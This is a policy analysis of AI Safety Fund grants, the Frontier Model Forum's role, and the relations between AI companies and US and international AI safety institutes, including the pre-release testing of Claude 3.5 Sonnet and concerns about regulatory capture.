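The fund received more than 100 proposals in the round, which also covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 recipients, who shared more than $5.2 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives their project titles, which the table puts more simply:

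| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitoring AI agents for scheming |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Overseeing networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated searches for biosecurity risks in models |
| FAR.AI | The gap between safety and adversaries in language models |
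| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers |
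| University of Toronto | Sanctions in groups of language models |

None of the titles mentions synthetic content, watermarks or deepfakes, but the Forum's annual report lists synthetic content among this round's subjects.

The fund arguably kept its promise. It had pledged the money for "safeguards in the design, use, and evaluation of AI models", and the Network's agenda includes safeguards built into models. The projects by Faculty AI and FAR.AI might count under that heading. But the Commerce Department had justified the money by pointing to fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse images, and none of the 11 projects appears to be mainly about these. The fund may simply have received too few good proposals on those subjects. The Forum did not mention the San Francisco pledge in its announcement or annual report, or say which grants fulfilled it.

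### From an outside manager to the Forum

In November 2024 the Commerce Department called the fund "independently administered", which was accurate at the time because the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy, ran it. The fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal.

The arrangement lasted about half a year longer. On 12 May 2025 (June, according to the Forum), the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close because it was short of new work and American non-profits were struggling to raise money. The Forum then took over the fund and awarded its second round. Researchers who had applied to an outside manager in January received their answers from an organization that the donor companies pay for and help oversee. Amazon and Meta, which are not among the fund's listed donors, also have seats on the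 Forum's board.

Meridian was closing, so the money needed a new manager, and nothing suggests that the companies engineered the change. A copy of the AI Safety Fund's notice about the move presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. It could be one, because people close to the developers may know which problems are urgent, but that connection is also the reason for having an outside manager.

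The choice of projects gives little sign that the donor companies interfered. Several of the researchers are looking for dangerous abilities or weaknesses in the kind of models these companies sell, and a company trying to avoid embarrassment would be unlikely to choose such projects. However, the Forum disclosed only that there had been "a rigorous review process", not who the reviewers were or whether company staff had any input.

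Both of Meridian's calls for proposals also limited projects to versions of models that companies had already deployed. The grants therefore could not help outsiders find problems in a model that a company was still deciding whether to release.

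## How much access companies should have to government safety institutes

Besides attending parts of the San Francisco meeting, AI companies had three ways to reach the US institute that year. They could join its advisory consortium, sign an agreement that let it test their models, or lobby Congress about its budget and legal basis. Each probably gave them more than attending the meeting did.

| Channel | What the company gets | What the government gets |
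|---|---|---|
| Seat in the US AISI Consortium | A part in drafting guidance, and early knowledge of it | Advice from more than 200 organizations |
| Testing agreement | Expert findings and suggestions before release | A look at a model before the public has it |
| Lobbying for the institute | Influence over its money, tasks and powers | Political support in Congress |
| Attendance at a Network meeting | Contact with officials from ten members at once | Practical advice on methods |

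### The Consortium

NIST set up the US AISI Consortium in early 2024 and expected members to contribute to one of nine areas of work, which CSIS lists. These included writing guidelines that could become industry standards, building benchmarks for harmful capabilities, improving red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), authenticating digital content, and defining the skills that AI workers need.

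When it joined as a founding member, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it hoped to "learn from and engage leaders across the space". Both are useful to a company, because a member hears early what official guidance may contain and can argue about a draft while it is still easy to change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also joined in the first group, so at least four companies were represented both directly and through the Forum. That hardly gave them control of a body with more than 200 members, including civil society groups. Staff time is a more likely source of imbalance, because a small charity can't send someone to every working group as a company with thousands of engineers can.

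### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Consortium membership did not oblige companies to share their models, so the institute needed separate agreements to get access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements in August 2024. The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, it planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. The agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking the law.

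The two institutes published their evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, the day before the San Francisco meeting opened. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran separate tests on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with Anthropic's previous version and two OpenAI models.

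| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. With 40 challenges, 2.5 percentage points is a single challenge. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) express uncertainty as the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts simply as solved or unsolved, the standard error for Claude is

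√(0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.074

or about 7 points, so the American cyber test could not separate the two models.

On multiple-choice questions about biology research, Claude scored well below human experts in every category the American institute tested except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested biology but withheld its findings. It may have good security reasons for doing so, but outsiders can't verify them.

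The institutes chose the tests, many of them existing public benchmarks, and published the results themselves, while Anthropic decided what they could see and when. The testers had only "a limited period of access" to a pre-release version, and they warned that users with more time would probably find better ways around its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published their results four weeks after the release. NIST's summary does not state whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

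The institutes also wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". At the meeting the next day, Raimondo said that developers should not release a system they can't certify as safe, Government Technology reported. Her institute had just published results for a system that had been on the market for a month, and those results could not show whether it was safe.

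The institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 the same way, and again shared their findings with the company before release. NIST lists three areas for that test instead of four. The missing one is safeguards, where Anthropic's model had done badly. The institutes may simply have been short of time.

### The letter to Congress

On 21 October, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a letter with 66 signatories (ITI and ARI, 2024). All six Forum members signed, including Anthropic and Google, which CSIS did not name. The Forum itself did not sign, in keeping with its promise not to lobby.

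The companies and groups wanted Congress to fund the institute and give it a legal basis. Committees in both chambers had already advanced bills to do this. The signatories described a body for research and for "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". They did not ask Congress to let it demand access to a model or block a release. Much of their argument was about American influence. They warned that without a strong institute, other countries might write the rules.

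Encode Justice, Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Policy, which are not industry groups, also signed. Their support suggests this was more than companies choosing a weak examiner for themselves. An institute with its own statute and budget is harder for anyone to pressure, including a company. Developers and their critics could both want that, for different reasons.

ARI and ITI also used the Consortium in their lobbying. In an earlier letter to Congress, they cited statements that its members, including ITI itself, had written for NIST's website. In a letter that July, according to CSIS, the two groups argued that the institute would help smaller firms that can't afford thorough testing of their own. Congress passed neither bill before the session ended.

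### Why the institutes need the companies

Claude is a closed model, so the institutes could not have tested it before its release without Anthropic's consent. The companies also have much of the knowledge of how to test such models, so an institute that did not work closely with their engineers would run worse tests.

CSIS supports the case for cooperation with an example from the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly and advertise good ratings. CSIS suggests that AI companies could likewise tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests.

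The comparison with NHTSA makes the institutes look stronger than they are. The Claude evaluation had no pass mark, and the testers said it should not be treated as an endorsement. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke contrasted the two systems: NHTSA shares its crash data with the public and prescribes national standards, whereas AI companies have worked with the government under voluntary arrangements. NHTSA also has easier access to the products it tests, because anyone can buy a car.

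### Capture, agendas and unequal access

The main objection to close contact is industry capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it examines. This can happen without bribes or threats, because the institute needs access to a company's next model and the company can refuse. An official who keeps this in mind may soften the wording of a report or drop a test.

The Claude evaluation is some evidence against capture, because the institutes published an unflattering result about the model's safeguards. But it was a fairly easy test of their independence. They added that the result was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, so Anthropic looked no worse than its rivals. It would have been much harder to publish a finding that one company's model was uniquely dangerous just before that model launched.

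Companies might also influence what an institute looks for. At the Institute for Advanced Study in September 2024, academics and civil society groups told the US institute that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, so tests of the model alone miss a lot. They wanted anthropologists and linguists to help design the tests. None of the four areas in the Claude evaluation covered bias or most of the other present-day harms they had raised. That was probably the government's choice more than Anthropic's, since the US institute was focusing on public safety and national security. But the Forum's priorities were much the same, so its members had little reason to object.

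DualChem is a more direct case. The data company Scale AI published the benchmark in October 2026 through a partnership with the US institute, to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Whoever writes a benchmark's questions partly decides what counts as dangerous. But the institute has about $10 million a year, and chemists who know about weapons are scarce. Accepting Scale AI's help seems sensible if government specialists check the questions.

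Civil society groups had some access to the institute, but much less than the big developers did. The institute consulted 15 organizations at the September session, and others had seats in the Consortium, whereas a developer's agreement covered every major new model. Participants in the session wanted more continuous contact. They proposed a worldwide system for reporting harms from AI, with a database that independent researchers could analyze, and suggested that governments might offer civil society groups incentives to contribute.

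New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) makes the related argument that technical experts are not enough. The think tank planned dialogues among civil society, academics, policymakers and business leaders, loosely inspired by the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed limiting nuclear risks during the Cold War.

Some of the inequality in access is justified, because developers have the models and it would be unwise to give every interested charity a dangerous system before release. This is a reason for close contact over testing, but it gives companies no special claim to help choose an institute's priorities. The people whom AI may harm have at least as good a case for being heard on those.

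### Observers without a vote

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wanted the Network to use companies' expertise and models while guarding against capture, and to include civil society, but its essay *Safer together* does not explain how. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) offered a more detailed plan in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

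One proposal had three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full voting rights. Countries newer to AI safety work would be associates, who could join working groups and follow decisions but not vote. Companies would be observers, along with universities, international organizations and others. Observers could give expert advice in particular working groups but would have no formal role in decisions.

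For companies, Adan and colleagues suggested further limits:

- The Network would invite them mainly where it needed their technical knowledge and the risk of capture was lower, for example to develop standard evaluation methods. A group on the Network's priorities "should not necessarily include companies".
- It would restrict their influence or make it visible, perhaps by inviting them only to some meetings or taking their views through formal consultations.
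- It would admit only companies that showed they took safety seriously, at minimum by keeping the voluntary commitments they had made at the White House and in Seoul.

Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to models before release, at least for now. They granted that this would allow more institutes to run tests, let companies deal with them all at once, and make countries' procedures more alike, but they thought the problems were greater. Detailed technical information could help others reproduce dangerous capabilities, especially if it reached rival states or members with weak cybersecurity. Companies might want to choose which members they shared information with, because the EU's AI Office has regulatory powers that the other members lack. The American and British institutes had the closest relationships with developers and might not want to duplicate those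 relationships at the Network level. The Network also had no way to make companies comply. Adan and colleagues thought the companies probably cooperated with the US and UK partly because they were located there and those governments could put pressure on them.

They saw a similar problem with sharing test results. If the institutes shared more of them, fewer would have to repeat the same tests, and members without access to a model could still learn about its risks. But a company might be less willing to sign an agreement with an institute that passed on the results.

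The security argument is strong. The points about what companies and the two leading institutes would prefer are realistic, but they also describe the dependence that worries critics. Under this plan, Kenya or Singapore would have to rely on whatever the US and UK chose to share, or wait for the release.

The condition for observer status could also cause problems, because the Network would lose some of the expertise it wanted if it excluded a leading developer for breaking a promise. Still, the plan gets the main distinction right by letting companies advise on how to test without giving them a vote on what the Network should do. The plan does not cover the national institutes, where companies have most of their influence. The members also left the Network's structure undecided in San Francisco.

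### From US AISI to CAISSI

In November 2024, Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told O'Brien and Ortutay (2024, *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*) that she saw "no reason to believe" the new Trump administration would reverse the US institute's work. She was largely right about the testing. By May 2026 the institute, renamed CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

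CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, and had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. But the commerce secretary had also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and best practices on commercial AI, which is awkward because the same small office examines the companies' models.

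By late October 2026 the institute had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November. Members of Congress had started asking about the missing reports in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the center might now alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

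The account of the reporting line comes from two unnamed people, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The end of publication is easier to confirm and probably matters more. The best evidence of the institute's independence in 2024 was a report that embarrassed a company, and the public can't judge unpublished evaluations. The White House also withheld details when it said on 3 August that it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

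### The Forum's own channel

The Forum's members have been exchanging information under their March 2025 agreement. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, the agreement covers matters such as new jailbreaks, evidence that someone is trying to break into a model, and signs that a model could help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

The companies have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, under legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve harmless or dangerous ends.

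The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership first, then build further channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". Such channels could be quick and useful, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. But governments would learn only what the companies had found and chosen to pass on, whereas an institute that tests a model itself can find things the developer missed or would rather not mention.

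### Mandatory testing and "regulatory capture"

In San Francisco in 2024, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing but added that governments would have to be careful about how they did it. He was answering a question, TIME reported, at an event whose hosts relied entirely on voluntary cooperation in their approach.

Two years later, Amodei outlined a much more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

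In arguments about regulation, that phrase usually means that established firms obtain rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The charge is partly fair here, because Anthropic is proposing rules for its own industry, and a rich company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. But the plan targets frontier labs, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever lab was ahead, which might be Anthropic.

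Critics of the institutes worry instead that officials will go easy on companies whose cooperation they need. Mandatory testing would help, because an institute with a legal right to see a model could publish a harsh report without losing access to the next one. But mandatory testing would not give institutes technical experts such as chemists, and those with small budgets would still rely heavily on the companies' engineers.
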